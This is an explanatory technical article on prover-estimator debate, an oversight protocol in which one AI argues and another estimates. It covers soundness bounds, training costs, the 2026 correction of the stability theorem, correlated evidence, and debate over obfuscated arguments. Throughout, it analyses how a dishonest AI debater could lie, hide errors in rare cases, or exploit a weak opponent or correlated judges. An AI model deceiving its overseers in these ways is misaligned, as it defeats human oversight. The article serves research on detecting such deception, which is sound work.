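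The size of the predictor depends heavily on how much the tester may see. In a debate, Alice sees Bob's distribution for the current claim but cannot ask him about others. Dwork and colleagues call this level "sample access" and show that the predictor then needs to be only about 1/δ² times as large as the tests. If the tester may also query the predictor about any other case, the size of their construction grows exponentially in 1/δ². Some exponential growth is unavoidable if counting groups of mutually connected points in a graph is as hard as it appears. Letting Alice question Bob about other claims, as the human debaters of 2019 could question each other, might therefore require a far larger Bob in the soundness theorem.

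### Building Bob one correction at a time

Alice commits to her strategy first, so the proof can treat it as fixed and construct a Bob for it. The construction for each round with a split is as follows.

1. Bob starts by giving all 2^q combinations of answers the same probability.
2. Someone who knows the true answers looks for a test whose average differs by at least δ between those answers and draws from Bob's distribution.
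3. Bob shifts the probability of each combination by an amount proportional to the test's value for it. If the true answers score higher on the test than his draws, combinations with high values gain probability. If they score lower, those combinations lose it.
4. The results may be negative or fail to add up to 1, so Bob moves to the nearest valid distribution.
5. The search resumes with the new estimates, and the construction ends when no test finds a difference of δ or more.

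To see how the estimates develop, suppose each yes-or-no claim is that the result of a certain scientific paper holds up. Half of the papers have published data, and all of their results hold up. Of the papers without data, half hold up, and nobody can tell which. Bob starts with an estimate of 0.5 for every paper. One available test returns 1 if a paper has published data and its result holds up, and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.5 for the true answers and 0.25 for Bob's draws, a gap of 0.25. In Dwork and colleagues' version of the construction, Bob then raises his estimate for papers with data by half the gap. The table shows each step until the gap is below 0.1.

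| Corrections so far | Papers with data | Papers without data | Gap the test finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.188 |
| 2 | 0.719 | 0.5 | 0.141 |
| 3 | 0.789 | 0.5 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.842 | 0.5 | 0.079 |

The estimate for papers without data never changes, because no test can separate the good results from the bad ones. A smaller δ would bring the other estimate closer to 1 but would require more corrections.

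The number of corrections is bounded because each one brings Bob closer to the truth by a minimum amount. Let p* be the true answer to a yes-or-no claim, p Bob's estimate, and s the test's value for "yes" minus its value for "no". The gap Δ that the test finds equals the average of (p* − p) · s, so s points, on average, from Bob's estimates towards the truth. Adding (Δ/2) · s to the estimates changes their average squared error by

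−Δ · E[(p* − p) · s] + (Δ²/4) · E[s²] ≤ −Δ² + Δ²/4 = −3Δ²/4.

An estimate of 0.5 has a squared error of at most 1/4, and every correction reduces that error by at least 3δ²/4. So there can be at most 1/(3δ²) corrections, or 33 if δ is 0.1.

For joint distributions over q answers, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use a general guarantee for online gradient descent, a method that adjusts its estimates after each of a series of losses. Here the loss at each step is the gap on the latest test. The guarantee limits how much worse Bob can do on average than the true answers, which would have zero loss on every test. By their calculation, his average gap over T steps is at most 3 · √(2^q/T). Every step had a gap of at least δ, so T is at most 9 · 2^q/δ². With δ = 0.1, this limit is 7,200 steps for three subclaims and 460,800 for nine.

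Neither bound depends on how hard the questions are. Even if the true answers would take a thousand years to compute, the construction needs no more corrections, because Bob only has to match what Alice's strategy can detect. The true answers determine which tests go into the list and the direction of each correction. Once the list is complete, Bob can apply it to a new question by querying Alice's strategy, without needing the true answer.

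### From indistinguishable estimates to the ceiling

The construction helps Bob because each of Alice's rewards is itself a test of his estimates.

At the opening, Alice receives r^(d+1) if an answer drawn from Bob's estimate matches hers. If her answer were compared with the true answer instead, her average reward would be r^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Since Bob's estimate is indistinguishable from the truth, her actual average reward is within δ of that value.

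In a middle round, Alice's reward depends on the answers drawn from Bob's new distribution and on his earlier estimate for the current claim. Replacing the drawn answers with the true ones changes her average reward by less than δ. With true answers, the rule M_D returns the truth about the current claim, so her reward measures how well she identified the direction of Bob's earlier error. This is a test of the distribution he gave one round before, and she gains less than δ from it as well. Her average reward for the round is therefore less than 2δ. In round 0 the judge supplies the true answer, so no replacement is needed and her average reward is less than δ.

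The opening, the d middle rounds and round 0 add at most (2d + 2) · δ to the first term of the ceiling, and setting δ to η/(2d + 2) gives the theorem. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues' printed total is (2d + 1) · δ, but the difference is too small to affect the result.)

Conversely, if Alice gains on average from her calls in some round, her calls are a test that distinguishes Bob's estimates from the truth and shows which way to correct those estimates.

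### Why nobody can run the construction

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their procedure "cannot be run". Every step compares Bob's estimates with the true answers to the subclaims. Computing those answers can take exponential time, and a developer who already had them would not need a debate.

Even someone who knew the answers would have to find a test that exposes Bob's errors, and the obvious method is to try every test in the collection. Dwork and colleagues explain that, for arbitrary collections, this search is as hard as a notoriously difficult learning problem. *Defensive Generation* (2026) removes part of this obstacle with an efficient method for rich classes of tests and for outcomes with many possible values. The method learns as data arrive and does not assume that the cases are independent. But it learns from observed outcomes, and a debate reveals the answer to only one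 of its smallest claims.

The theorem therefore proves that a suitable Bob exists for each Alice and is not too large, but not that training finds him. In training, Alice has to take over the search for tests, and her incentive is the reward she gains whenever she finds an exploitable pattern in Bob's estimates. Bob's loss then gives him a reason to correct the pattern. This resembles the construction in the proof, but the corrections are noisier, and they change neural network weights that also affect all of Bob's other estimates. Only experiments can show how close such training comes to the Bob in the proof.

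### Correct answers in equilibrium

The floor and the ceiling together imply that Alice answers nearly all questions correctly in equilibrium. Let m be the honest minimum, 1/ρ^(d+1). Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that provability and stability each fail with probability at most εm and that Bob may be large enough for η to equal εm. They also allow both players to fall short of their best strategy by α, which must be less than εm. In every such approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader,

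P[A(x) = L(x)] > 1 − 5ε.

To see why, suppose Alice answers a share γ of the questions wrongly. By the soundness theorem, some Bob would hold her to (1 − γ) · m + η. The Bob she actually faces may be worse than this one by up to α, so in equilibrium she earns at most

(1 − γ) · m + η + α.

She could instead have committed to the honest strategy. On most questions it earns at least m, whatever Bob does. On the share of at most 2εm where one of the conditions fails, it may lose up to about a point, which lowers her average to roughly m − 2εm. In equilibrium no other strategy can beat hers by more than α, so

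(1 − γ) · m + η + α ≥ m − 2εm − α.

Rearranging gives γ · m ≤ 2εm + η + 2α. Since η = εm and α < εm, γ is less than 5ε. Of this 5ε, 2ε comes from questions without suitable arguments, ε from the limit on Bob's size, and 2ε from imperfect training.

In the example with votes of nine, aiming for 95% correct answers means setting ε to 0.01, which makes η about 0.00016. Training then has to bring each player's score within η points of what its best strategy would earn, when the last round alone is worth a full point.

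Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a developer can tell whether training has succeeded from Alice's average payoff. The ceiling supports this as long as Bob is close to his best reply. In the example, with η and α both at 0.00016, if Alice averages 0.016 against such a Bob, she must be answering about 96% of questions correctly. But she may also average 0.016 by lying to a badly trained Bob, so a developer would need an independent check that Bob is strong, such as training him further against a frozen Alice to see whether her payoff falls.

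### How large Bob has to be

The theorem allows Bob a circuit of size

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²),

where n is the length of the question in bits and each gate may query Alice's strategy. One factor of 2^q comes from the number of corrections and another from adjusting every combination of answers in each of them. The third allows Bob to output the whole distribution. The dependence on q is severe. The factor 2^(3q) is 512 for three subclaims, 32,768 for five, and about 134 million for nine.

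Work on a related problem in cryptography indicates how much of this might be avoidable. The task there is to imitate ℓ bits of extra information that may be hard to compute from the rest of the data. The imitation has to fool a given collection of tests, much as Bob's estimates have to fool Alice. *Simulating Auxiliary Inputs, Revisited* (2015) gives a method that needs about 2^(5ℓ)/ε² times as much computation as the tests, where ε is the largest difference a test may detect. Chen, Chung and Liao (2018), in *On the Complexity of Simulating Auxiliary Input*, reduced this factor to about 2^ℓ/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. They also proved that, under a mild restriction, no method that uses the tests only as black boxes can do better. If the same held for debate, the factor for nine subclaims could fall from 134 million to 512, but it would still double with every further subclaim. The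 comparison is loose, because these tests are not given the imitator's probabilities, whereas Alice sees Bob's.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues knew of a method, which Dwork's group had published in 2022, whose overhead depends less strongly on q. But that overhead also grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies Alice could use. For a neural network, this logarithm is about as large as the number of weights, which can be several billion. When q is small, a few more factors of 2^q add less overhead than a factor of several billion.

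The other large term is 1/η². The allowance must be well below the honest minimum, or a lying Alice could earn as much as a truthful one. In the example with votes of nine and ε = 0.01, 1/η² is about 37 million. If the constant hidden in the O-notation were 1, Bob's circuit would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ gates for every bit of the question, although the full argument has only 9⁶, or 531,441, smallest claims.

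This comparison becomes more favorable in deeper debates only if ρ² is less than q. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a polynomial saving over checking the whole argument when ρ is much smaller than q, but their formula implies this stricter condition. Because η has to shrink along with the honest minimum, Bob's size grows like ρ^(2d), while the number of smallest claims grows like q^d. Unanimous majorities meet the condition, since their ρ is below 2 and its square is below q even when q is 3. The vote of 12 studies with 8 in favor does not, because its ρ is 4 and the square of 4 is more than 12. For unanimous votes of nine, again with a hidden constant of 1 and even without the factor n, Bob's circuit stays larger than the number of smallest claims until the depth reaches 38.

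These figures are upper bounds from a proof, and a trained network may do the same job with far less. They also measure machine computation, which is much easier to obtain than human judgment. The judge evaluates only one small claim per debate, however large Bob is.

### How many debates training needs

The reward for honesty also has to be large enough for training to detect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that under the older recursive rules, a Bob who picks subclaims at random needs q^d debates on average to catch one lie. In prover-estimator debate, the gap between the rewards for honesty and lying is on the order of 1/ρ^d, and they infer that about ρ^d debates are enough for a useful training signal. For votes of nine at depth 6, ρ^d is 34 and ρ^(d+1) is about 61, while q^d is 531,441.

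This inference assumes that a small gap in average reward is as easy to notice as a rare event. Under the older rules, a truthful Alice who knows her argument never loses, so one loss is strong evidence of a lie. In prover-estimator debate, a truthful Alice can also lose points in some debates, so only her average is informative. The number of debates needed to measure an average depends on how much the payoffs vary, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not calculate that number. The figures that follow are a new calculation, for the votes of nine, of how many debates are needed for a difference of two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance.

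The estimate of ρ^d is still fairly good when Bob denies a true claim at the opening and then drifts towards the truth while staying consistent. Alice earns 0.029 on average, all from the judge's answer, and the draws in the middle rounds give her payoff a standard deviation of 0.17. It takes about 140 debates to show that her average is above zero, roughly four times ρ^d. The variance is small because it shrinks along with Bob's errors.

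A developer could remove this noise. Bob states his whole distribution, so in each round Alice could receive her exact average reward over that distribution instead of a reward based on one randomly drawn combination. For nine subclaims, that means evaluating M_D on 512 combinations. Alice's average rewards would stay the same, so both theorems would still hold.

Lying is harder to tell from honesty by average score when neither AI knows the answer to the last claim. Suppose Alice lies using the recipe of Barnes and Christiano, in which each subclaim is as likely to be true as false as far as anyone can tell. Bob honestly gives the last claim a probability of 0.5. If Alice calls this too high or too low, she gains or loses half a point, so her average is zero. Distinguishing that average from the honest minimum of 0.0163 takes about 3,700 debates, which is ρ^(2(d+1)). Exact averages would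 not help here, because the noise comes from which claims happen to be true. Alice could avoid this noise by saying "about right", but the honest strategy never uses that call, and a half-trained model may not use it reliably.

The table compares the two estimates with the number of smallest claims for several kinds of argument.

| Every split in the argument | Depth | Smallest claims, q^d | Favorable case, ρ^d | Unfavorable case, ρ^(2(d+1)) |
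|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 9, all true | 6 | 531,441 | 34 | 3,748 |
| Majority of 5, all true | 6 | 15,625 | 21 | 1,276 |
| Majority of 9, six true | 6 | 531,441 | 729 | 4,782,969 |
| All of 10 | 3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000,000 |

When the majorities are unanimous, debate needs far fewer human judgments than checking every smallest claim, even in the unfavorable case. If only six of nine subclaims are true, debate may need more judgments than checking every claim. The comparison is somewhat unfair to debate, because checking every claim settles only one question, while training spreads the debates over many questions and what Alice learns from one can carry over to others.

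Confirming from the average payoff that training has succeeded takes much more data. In the unfavorable case, measuring that average to within 0.00016, the figure in the equilibrium theorem, would require about 37 million debates.

### Averages and individual questions

The ceiling applies to the average over the training collection, so Alice may still gain by lying on particular questions. With η at 0.00016, she could gain a full point from a lie on one question in about 6,000 without exceeding the ceiling. The equilibrium theorem has the same limitation: if it guarantees 95% correct answers, the other 5% could include the questions on which a mistake would do the most harm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the payoff in any one debate is imperfectly correlated with correctness. They believed that an average-case analysis was necessary and left open how to make that precise.

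Li, Brown-Cohen and colleagues later changed the protocol to obtain a guarantee for every individual question. In their version, Bob draws the next subclaim using weights from the second linear program for ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her wrong answers would reverse it, so the weights of those answers add up to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, or Alice would already have lost. Bob therefore picks a subclaim she answered wrongly with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever her strategy.

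For votes of nine at depth 6, Bob catches a lie in at least one debate in 34, so about 100 debates on the same question expose it with 95% probability. An honest Alice with a suitable argument wins all of those debates, so a single loss shows that she did not have such an argument. In this protocol, roughly ρ^d debates are enough to expose a lie.

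## Independent evidence and the 2026 correction of the theorem

Li and colleagues' protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, so both are useful only to the extent that true claims have stable arguments. Such arguments looked easy to get in June 2025, because the first version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper included Theorem 8.3, under which any suitable problem could be made stable if enough independent evidence supported its smallest claims. The July 2026 version changed the definition of stability behind the theorem and dropped the theorem.

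### What the first version promised

The 2025 definition used conditional probabilities. Bob took the subclaims in order and gave the probability that each was true given the history, which is the sequence of answers already drawn for earlier subclaims. A random draw then settled the subclaim. A decomposition was (ε, ρ)-stable if the probability of the parent claim was off by at most ρ · ε whenever Bob's probability for every subclaim was within ε of the true probability after every possible history.

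Theorem 8.3 achieved ρ = 1/2, so the error bound halved with each level up. If the smallest claims were off by 5%, a claim ten levels up would be off by at most 0.005%. The main theorem guaranteed a truthful Alice an average reward of at least (1 − ε)/n, where n is the question's length in bits. For a 1,000-bit question with ε at 5%, that is 0.00095.

The method was majority voting. Brown-Cohen and Irving trace it to John von Neumann, who used it to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. It requires the problem to be *s-supported*, meaning each smallest claim has s pieces of evidence and each piece is almost certainly right, whatever the other pieces show. The proof requires this probability to be above 1 − ε/4n. The construction works upward from the evidence.

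1. Write the argument as a circuit in which every gate combines its inputs with "and" or "or".
2. For each input to a gate, make κ copies of everything below it, and give each copy its own fresh evidence.
3. Take the majority of the κ copies and pass only that result to the gate.
4. Do the same one layer up, copying everything built so far.

An argument with d layers therefore needs κ^d pieces of evidence for each of its smallest claims.

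The earlier claim that a program passed all its tests is true but fragile, because it needs all ten packages to have passed. Suppose 21 independent checks vote on each package. Under the 2025 definition with ε at 5%, Bob could give each check at most a 5% chance of failing, whatever the draws for the other checks had been. He could do the most harm by making the errors independent. At least 11 of the 21 checks on a package would then fail about once in a billion draws, and the chance that any of the ten packages lost its vote would be about one in 90 million. This is far below the 2.5% that the definition allowed, so the argument counted as stable.

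The theorem required a great deal of evidence. Suppose ε is again 5%, the argument has two levels and about 25,600 smallest claims, and the question is about that many bits long. If the constants hidden in the formulas are 1, each gate has 160 inputs and each input needs 21 votes, so every split has 3,360 subclaims. Each smallest claim needs 441 independent pieces of evidence, and each piece may be wrong only about once in two million times.

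### Where the old proof breaks

In a footnote to the July 2026 version, Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the earlier main theorem contained an error caused by their definition of stability. The old definition limited changes in conditional probabilities, and the new one limits changes in marginal probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the paper as authors, found and fixed the error. The footnote does not explain the step that fails, so what follows is a reconstruction.

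In both the old and new proofs, a truthful Alice moves to the subclaim where Bob's error is largest. The old proof then used stability to conclude that Bob's error on the parent claim was at most half as large. But the definition of stability requires his errors to be small after every history, and Alice saw his probabilities only for the history that the random draws had produced. Bob could therefore confine his large errors to histories that rarely came up.

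Suppose a majority vote decides a claim with 101 subclaims, all true. Bob gives each of the first 50 a probability of 0.999. If all 50 draws come out true, he gives the other 51 a probability of 1. As soon as one draw comes out false, he declares every remaining subclaim false, and the vote goes against the claim.

At least one of the 50 draws is false 4.9% of the time, so Bob's answers make the true claim false with that probability. In the other 95.1% of debates, the worst error Alice can find is 0.001. If Bob's worst error were 0.001 after every history, the old definition would limit the error in the claim to about 0.0005. The actual error, 0.049, is nearly a hundred times as large.

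The proof still fails when errors are averaged over the draws. In the rare debates where a draw comes out false, Alice finds subclaims on which Bob is completely wrong, which raises the average error she can pursue to 0.0497. The error on the claim itself is 0.0488, or 0.98 times that average, and the proof needed it to be at most 0.5 times.

Marginal probabilities average over all histories, so the lie can't be hidden in only some of them. Each of the last 51 subclaims is false in 4.9% of Bob's draws, so its marginal probability is 0.951. Under the July 2026 rules, Alice sees that number in every debate, even when the draw that triggers the lie has not occurred.

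The old rules also seem to have had a problem when Alice lied, which the footnote does not mention. After Alice chose a subclaim, the conditional probability carried over to the next round. In the primality lie with only two intervals, Alice claims that x is prime and that neither half of the range contains a factor. Exactly one of the halves does, and as far as anyone can tell, it is equally likely to be either.

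Bob honestly gives the first half a 50% chance of being free of factors. Suppose a draw from this estimate comes out "free". Since exactly one half contains a factor, his conditional probability that the second half is free is 0. But the draw carries no information about x, so the second half is still free in half of all such debates. Alice moves to the second half, calls this probability too low, and gains half the stakes on average. If the draw is "not free", Bob's probability for the second half is 1, and she gains as much by calling it too high.

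Bob could ignore the draw and always give the second half 50%. Both halves would then come out free of factors a quarter of the time, which contradicts his opening estimate that x is certainly not prime. Alice would gain a quarter of that round's stakes by calling the opening estimate too low. Under the corrected rules, Bob can say that exactly one half contains a factor and still carry over a probability of 50% for either half, and Alice gains nothing on average.

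### What changes with marginal probabilities

Because Bob may now correlate his errors however he likes, ρ is at least 1 for any rule whose result can change. This rules out the old factor of 1/2, and the error bound never shrinks from one level to the next one up. If the smallest claims may be off by up to 5%, the bound for a claim ten levels above them is at least 5%, however much evidence Alice collects.

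Voting can even make an argument less stable. Having 21 checks vote on each of the ten packages raises the ρ of the claim about them from 10 to 19.1. Bob can pick one package at a time and declare 11 of its checks failed. If he is allowed to be wrong about each check 5% of the time, he can make each package lose its vote 9.5% of the time. If he never makes two packages lose together, he can make the whole claim false 95% of the time. Under the old definition, the same 5% gave him a one in 90 million chance of making the claim false.

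This explains why Theorem 8.3 does not hold in its original form. The July 2026 version offers no general replacement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the question of exactly which problems have stable arguments. A majority vote can still have a low ρ when the claim is about a majority. But adding votes underneath an argument that needs every one of its parts does not make that argument robust.

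The construction would also be impractical under the new rules, because a joint distribution over 3,360 subclaims covers 2^3360 combinations. Under the old rules, Bob had to give only 3,360 probabilities for such a split.

The guaranteed reward did not necessarily fall much. If Alice repeatedly halves a proof with n steps, ρ is 2 and there are log₂ n levels, so the new minimum is 1/(2n), about half of what the first version guaranteed for a question of n bits. The old definition did not count such an argument as stable, because two errors of ε in an "and" can add up to nearly 2ε. The correction therefore admits more kinds of argument, each with its own reduction in the guaranteed reward, but removes the method that was supposed to keep that reduction small for nearly all well-supported arguments.

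### Evidence with a shared cause

Theorem 8.3 also depended on the evidence actually being independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note from August 2026, examines what happens when it isn't. The note addresses the first version of the paper, which warned that independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles".

Suppose 101 laboratories test the same water sample for contamination, each laboratory is wrong 5% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least 51 of them are wrong is about 7 × 10⁻³⁹. Now suppose instead that every laboratory buys its reagent from the same supplier, and all the errors come from bad batches, which are 5% of the total. A bad batch makes every result wrong, so the majority is wrong 5% of the time, no matter how many laboratories use that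 supplier.

A judge who checks only one laboratory's result finds a 5% error rate whether the laboratories' errors are independent or share a cause. To tell the difference, the judge has to check two laboratories' results on the same sample. Both are wrong 0.25% of the time if the errors are independent and 5% of the time if they share a cause. But in prover-estimator debate the judge settles only one smallest claim per debate, so ordinary debates never let the judge check both results for the same sample.

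A standard way to describe the loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of independent pieces of evidence whose average would be equally reliable. For k pieces with the same error rate,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ),

where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two pieces. It is 0 when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when they always occur together. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 101 laboratories are worth about 50 independent ones, and no number of further laboratories could bring the total to 100.

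AI systems can have far higher correlations than that. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine language models from seven families on judging how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. It compared their answers with the majority label from 100 human annotators. By this formula, the nine models were worth about two independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.44. The figure applies to those models on that dataset, but it is a reason not to count agreement among similar models as independent evidence.

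*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes averaged errors, and that a majority vote can fail in ways an average does not reveal. In every row of the table below, each of the 101 laboratories is wrong exactly 5% of the time, and only how their errors coincide changes.

| Laboratories wrong on a sample | Correlation | Effective sample size | Majority wrong |
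|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 101 | 7 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| Usually 4 or 5, rarely 51 | 0 | 101 | 0.22% |
| Usually 3 or 4, sometimes 51 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 2.4% |
| None, or 51 chosen at random | 0.47 | 2.1 | 9.9% |
| None, or all 101 | 1 | 1 | 5% |

In the second row, no two laboratories' results are correlated, yet the majority is wrong about once in 450 samples. Checking pairs of laboratories would not reveal this danger, which appears only when many results are examined together.

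The forum note incorrectly describes the shared cause in the last row as the worst case for whatever correlation exists. When all 101 laboratories fail together, 50 of the failures are unnecessary, since 51 are a majority. If only 51 randomly chosen laboratories fail at a time, bad samples can occur almost twice as often without raising any laboratory's error rate. The majority is then wrong 9.9% of the time, although the correlation is less than half as high.

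The note bases its claim on Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity with known variance can be far above its average. The upper limit is valid here, but it is close to the true worst case only when the correlation is below about 0.47. For perfectly correlated errors, the inequality gives an upper limit of 19% on how often the majority is wrong, although the majority can then be wrong no more often than a single laboratory.

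*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* suggests using the inequality as a safeguard. Someone would estimate the correlation from many past debates with the same prover, and the judge would reject a vote if the resulting limit on its error was too high. For 101 laboratories with a correlation of 0.01, the limit is 0.45%, which is much more sensible to rely on than 7 × 10⁻³⁹. Estimating the correlation would require extra checks on several pieces of evidence from the same debate. As the note acknowledges, a patient adversary could also build up a clean record before exploiting a shared weakness.

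The corrected theorem protects Alice from Bob's stated probabilities without any such estimate, because the definition of ρ already assumes the worst arrangement of his errors. For a unanimous vote of 101, ρ is 101/51, or about 1.98, and multiplying that by 5% gives the 9.9% in the table. The theorem does not protect against laboratories that really are wrong together. If the judge accepts their results, the protocol treats the mistaken majority as the truth and rewards Alice for agreeing with it.

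## Which true claims have stable arguments

Since the correction of 2026, there is no general method for turning good evidence into a stable argument. Some true claims have stable arguments anyway, but others may have none that Alice can find. For those, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that their protocol "errs on the side of safety", which means it rejects her argument even if both AIs know her answer is right.

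### A long proof and a large review

Whether an argument is rejected depends on the developer's choice of ρ. The developer can raise ρ to admit a more fragile argument, but this lowers Alice's guaranteed reward, and eventually checking every smallest claim would take no more work.

Suppose two arguments each split a main claim into nine smaller claims, then split each of those into nine, and do so once more, ending with 729 claims. One argument is a proof, in which every step has to hold. The other is a review of 729 studies that all support the same conclusion, with a majority vote at each level.

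A single wrong step can ruin the proof, so its ρ is 9 and ρ^d is 729. Reversing the review's conclusion takes at least 125 wrong studies, because five of nine have to fail at every level, so the review's ρ is 1.8 and ρ^d is about 5.8. A proof of a false conclusion may have only one bad step, which a random check would find once in 729 tries, while a random check of a review with a false conclusion finds a wrong study at least 17% of the time.

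Stability measures how likely someone is to notice that an argument is wrong when they see only a small part of it. It does not measure how well supported a claim is, since a correct proof usually gives more certainty than any number of studies.

Fragile arguments cause little trouble when they are short. Under the doubly-efficient protocol of 2024, Alice can write out all 729 steps of the proof, Bob reads them, and the judge checks one. Neither protocol helps much with fragile arguments that are too long to write out.

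Barnes and Christiano wanted a method that could reward a model for honestly reporting anything it knows, because a model that recommends a plan may foresee a consequence that people would dislike, and its supervisors need a way to reward it for telling them. Prover-estimator debate may not provide that reward if every argument for the warning is long and fragile.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes raised this limit in 2025 in the comments under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive debate. Barnes also called the paper's title a bit misleading and expected it to change. The July 2026 version kept the title, although its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

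The objection is that a protocol that rejects both honest and dishonest fragile arguments does not solve the original problem. According to Barnes, the 2020 post asked how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. It was already clear that a judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was completeness, because this policy also throws out the honest arguments.

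Barnes then points out that the protocol does not handle the original examples, such as the two arguments about whether a large number is prime. The honest debater's proof begins by claiming that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the primality test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no factor below some value and none above it. Each argument needs both of its claims to be true, and the same holds when those claims are split further.

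Barnes was writing about the first version of the paper, which excluded both arguments. The corrected theorem allows the honest one, and Alice can then earn more by giving it than by lying. But if the proof has 1,024 steps, ρ^d is also 1,024. Debate then saves nothing over checking every step, so the objection still holds in practice.

Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked which claims might lack a stable argument. Barnes replied that stability has to be weighed against compactness, and that the important quantity is how quickly exploring the argument reveals the dishonest debater. A very deep argument can be slow to explore even if every split is stable. Fifteen levels of unanimous votes of nine have a ρ^d of about 6,700, the same as for a proof with 6,700 steps.

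Finally, Barnes argues that debaters may know things for which no compact and stable argument exists, and cites Paul Christiano's example of unsupervised translation. A model is trained on large amounts of text in English and in another language, without any translations between them. It may learn to understand both languages well. Suppose Alice says that a foreign word means "river" rather than "canal". Her evidence is thousands of sentences, each slightly favoring "river".

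To see what one sentence shows about the word's meaning, the judge has to know what the sentence's other words mean, and those meanings are just as open to dispute. So although this looks like a good case for a majority vote, the argument keeps growing without reaching claims that the judge can settle. Alice may also be unable to say which sentences taught her the word, just as a bilingual person cannot list the conversations in which they learned one. Provability may then fail too, even if each vote is stable.

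Barnes and Christiano had described a similar gap in human expertise. Experts can be justified in being 90% confident in an answer far more often than they can write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson.

Barnes conceded that such cases might be rare, and that the human debaters of 2019 might have built more stable arguments if they had used more independent lines of evidence. Barnes also thought it plausible that the 2020 method for constructing obfuscated arguments doesn't work for every claim, depending on how the debaters' knowledge is organized.

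Barnes saw another possible solution in a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Mathematicians checking a proof about primality tests have concepts that let them quickly see whether a proposed lemma is correct, but they have no comparable way to see which interval contains a factor. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* had tried something similar in 2024 by letting Bob give Alice test problems that he had already solved. Such a protocol could accept long and fragile arguments, as long as the debaters could locate any flaws in them. It still could not reach knowledge that no argument people understand can support.

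### The replies

Irving agreed with Barnes that the question remained open, and hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments. Jacob Pfau, who had written about debate with Irving, asked why the result should not count as a significant update. Pfau suggested that many people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realized that these arguments need only be a problem for completeness. His point is compatible with Barnes's, since the theorem can leave the problem Barnes had in mind unsolved and still be news to people who feared that liars would always win.

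Pfau also expected language models to keep applying what they learn on checkable tasks to questions that are harder to check. The practical value of debate would then depend on the resources needed to make this transfer more reliable. On that view, Alice may answer a question correctly even if debate cannot reward her for it, so a gap in the guarantee does less harm. But this requires her honesty to extend from claims with stable arguments to claims without them, and neither theorem covers that.

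To find out how often stable arguments exist, Pfau proposed a set of "proof advice" problems. The debaters, but not the judge, see a textbook proof of theorem X, and they debate whether it uses theorem Y. Checking the mathematics does not settle this, because a dishonest debater can present a different correct proof. The debaters have to argue about which approach would be natural or clear. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like here, which makes the problems a hard test for the theory. The answers are easy to grade because the experimenters can check the book.

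### Why algebra does not make every argument stable

In reply to Kwa, Irving named stability, compactness and provability as requirements. The algebraic rewriting he had in mind, which replaces a problem with its *multilinear extension*, fails the provability requirement. An example shows how the rewriting works and where it fails.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that 55 is prime. If 55 is not prime, it must have a factor between 2 and 7. The numbers from 0 to 7 can each be written with three binary digits a, b and c. In a table of these eight numbers, each number from 2 to 7 that divides 55 gets a 1, and the rest get a 0. The only 1 is at 5, which is 101 in binary. To defend her claim, Alice has to present a table of all zeros, which is wrong in only one of the eight places.

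The formula a(1 − b)c produces the true table, since it equals 1 when the digits are 101 and 0 for the other seven combinations. It can also be evaluated when a, b and c are any whole numbers from 0 to 100, using arithmetic that returns to 0 after 100. The table then has 1,030,301 entries, of which 1,000,000 are not zero. Alice's table of zeros is therefore wrong in 97% of places, and checking one entry at random would almost certainly expose her.

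But Alice has to know the new entries. One of them is at a = 1, b = 51 and c = 51. In this arithmetic 51 acts as one half, because twice 51 is 102, which wraps around to 1. With b and c set to one half, the factor's last two digits don't affect the entry. It is 76 if the factor's first digit is 1 and 0 if that digit is 0, so it reveals which half of the range contains the factor. For the product of two large secret primes, about a thousand such entries would reveal the whole factor. If Alice cannot factor the number, she cannot answer claims about these entries either, so the rewritten argument is not provable.

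If the number is prime, every entry is zero and Alice knows it. But a human judge can't tell the value of a new entry at a glance, because each one is a weighted sum of all the original answers. If the debate splits the sum into smaller sums, an error in any one of them changes the total, so the argument is as fragile as before.

### Separating mathematics from evidence

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest another way to handle fragile arguments. Their "optimistic hope" is that all relevant problems fall into two classes: those that depend precisely on every part, such as mathematical proofs, and those that don't, such as scientific findings from noisy data. Debaters could then write the mathematical parts in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

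Suppose a bridge design is safe only if nine calculations are correct and the steel is as strong as its supplier says. If the debate treats all ten subclaims alike, ρ is 10. Once Lean verifies the nine calculations, Bob cannot cast doubt on them. Only the claim about the steel can still reverse the conclusion, so ρ falls to 1. Alice can then support that claim with several independent tests.

This works even for very long proofs, because a computer checks them. But Lean verifies the proof of a formal statement, and someone still has to judge whether that statement means the same as the original claim. In the bridge example, the calculations could all be correct but leave out the wind.

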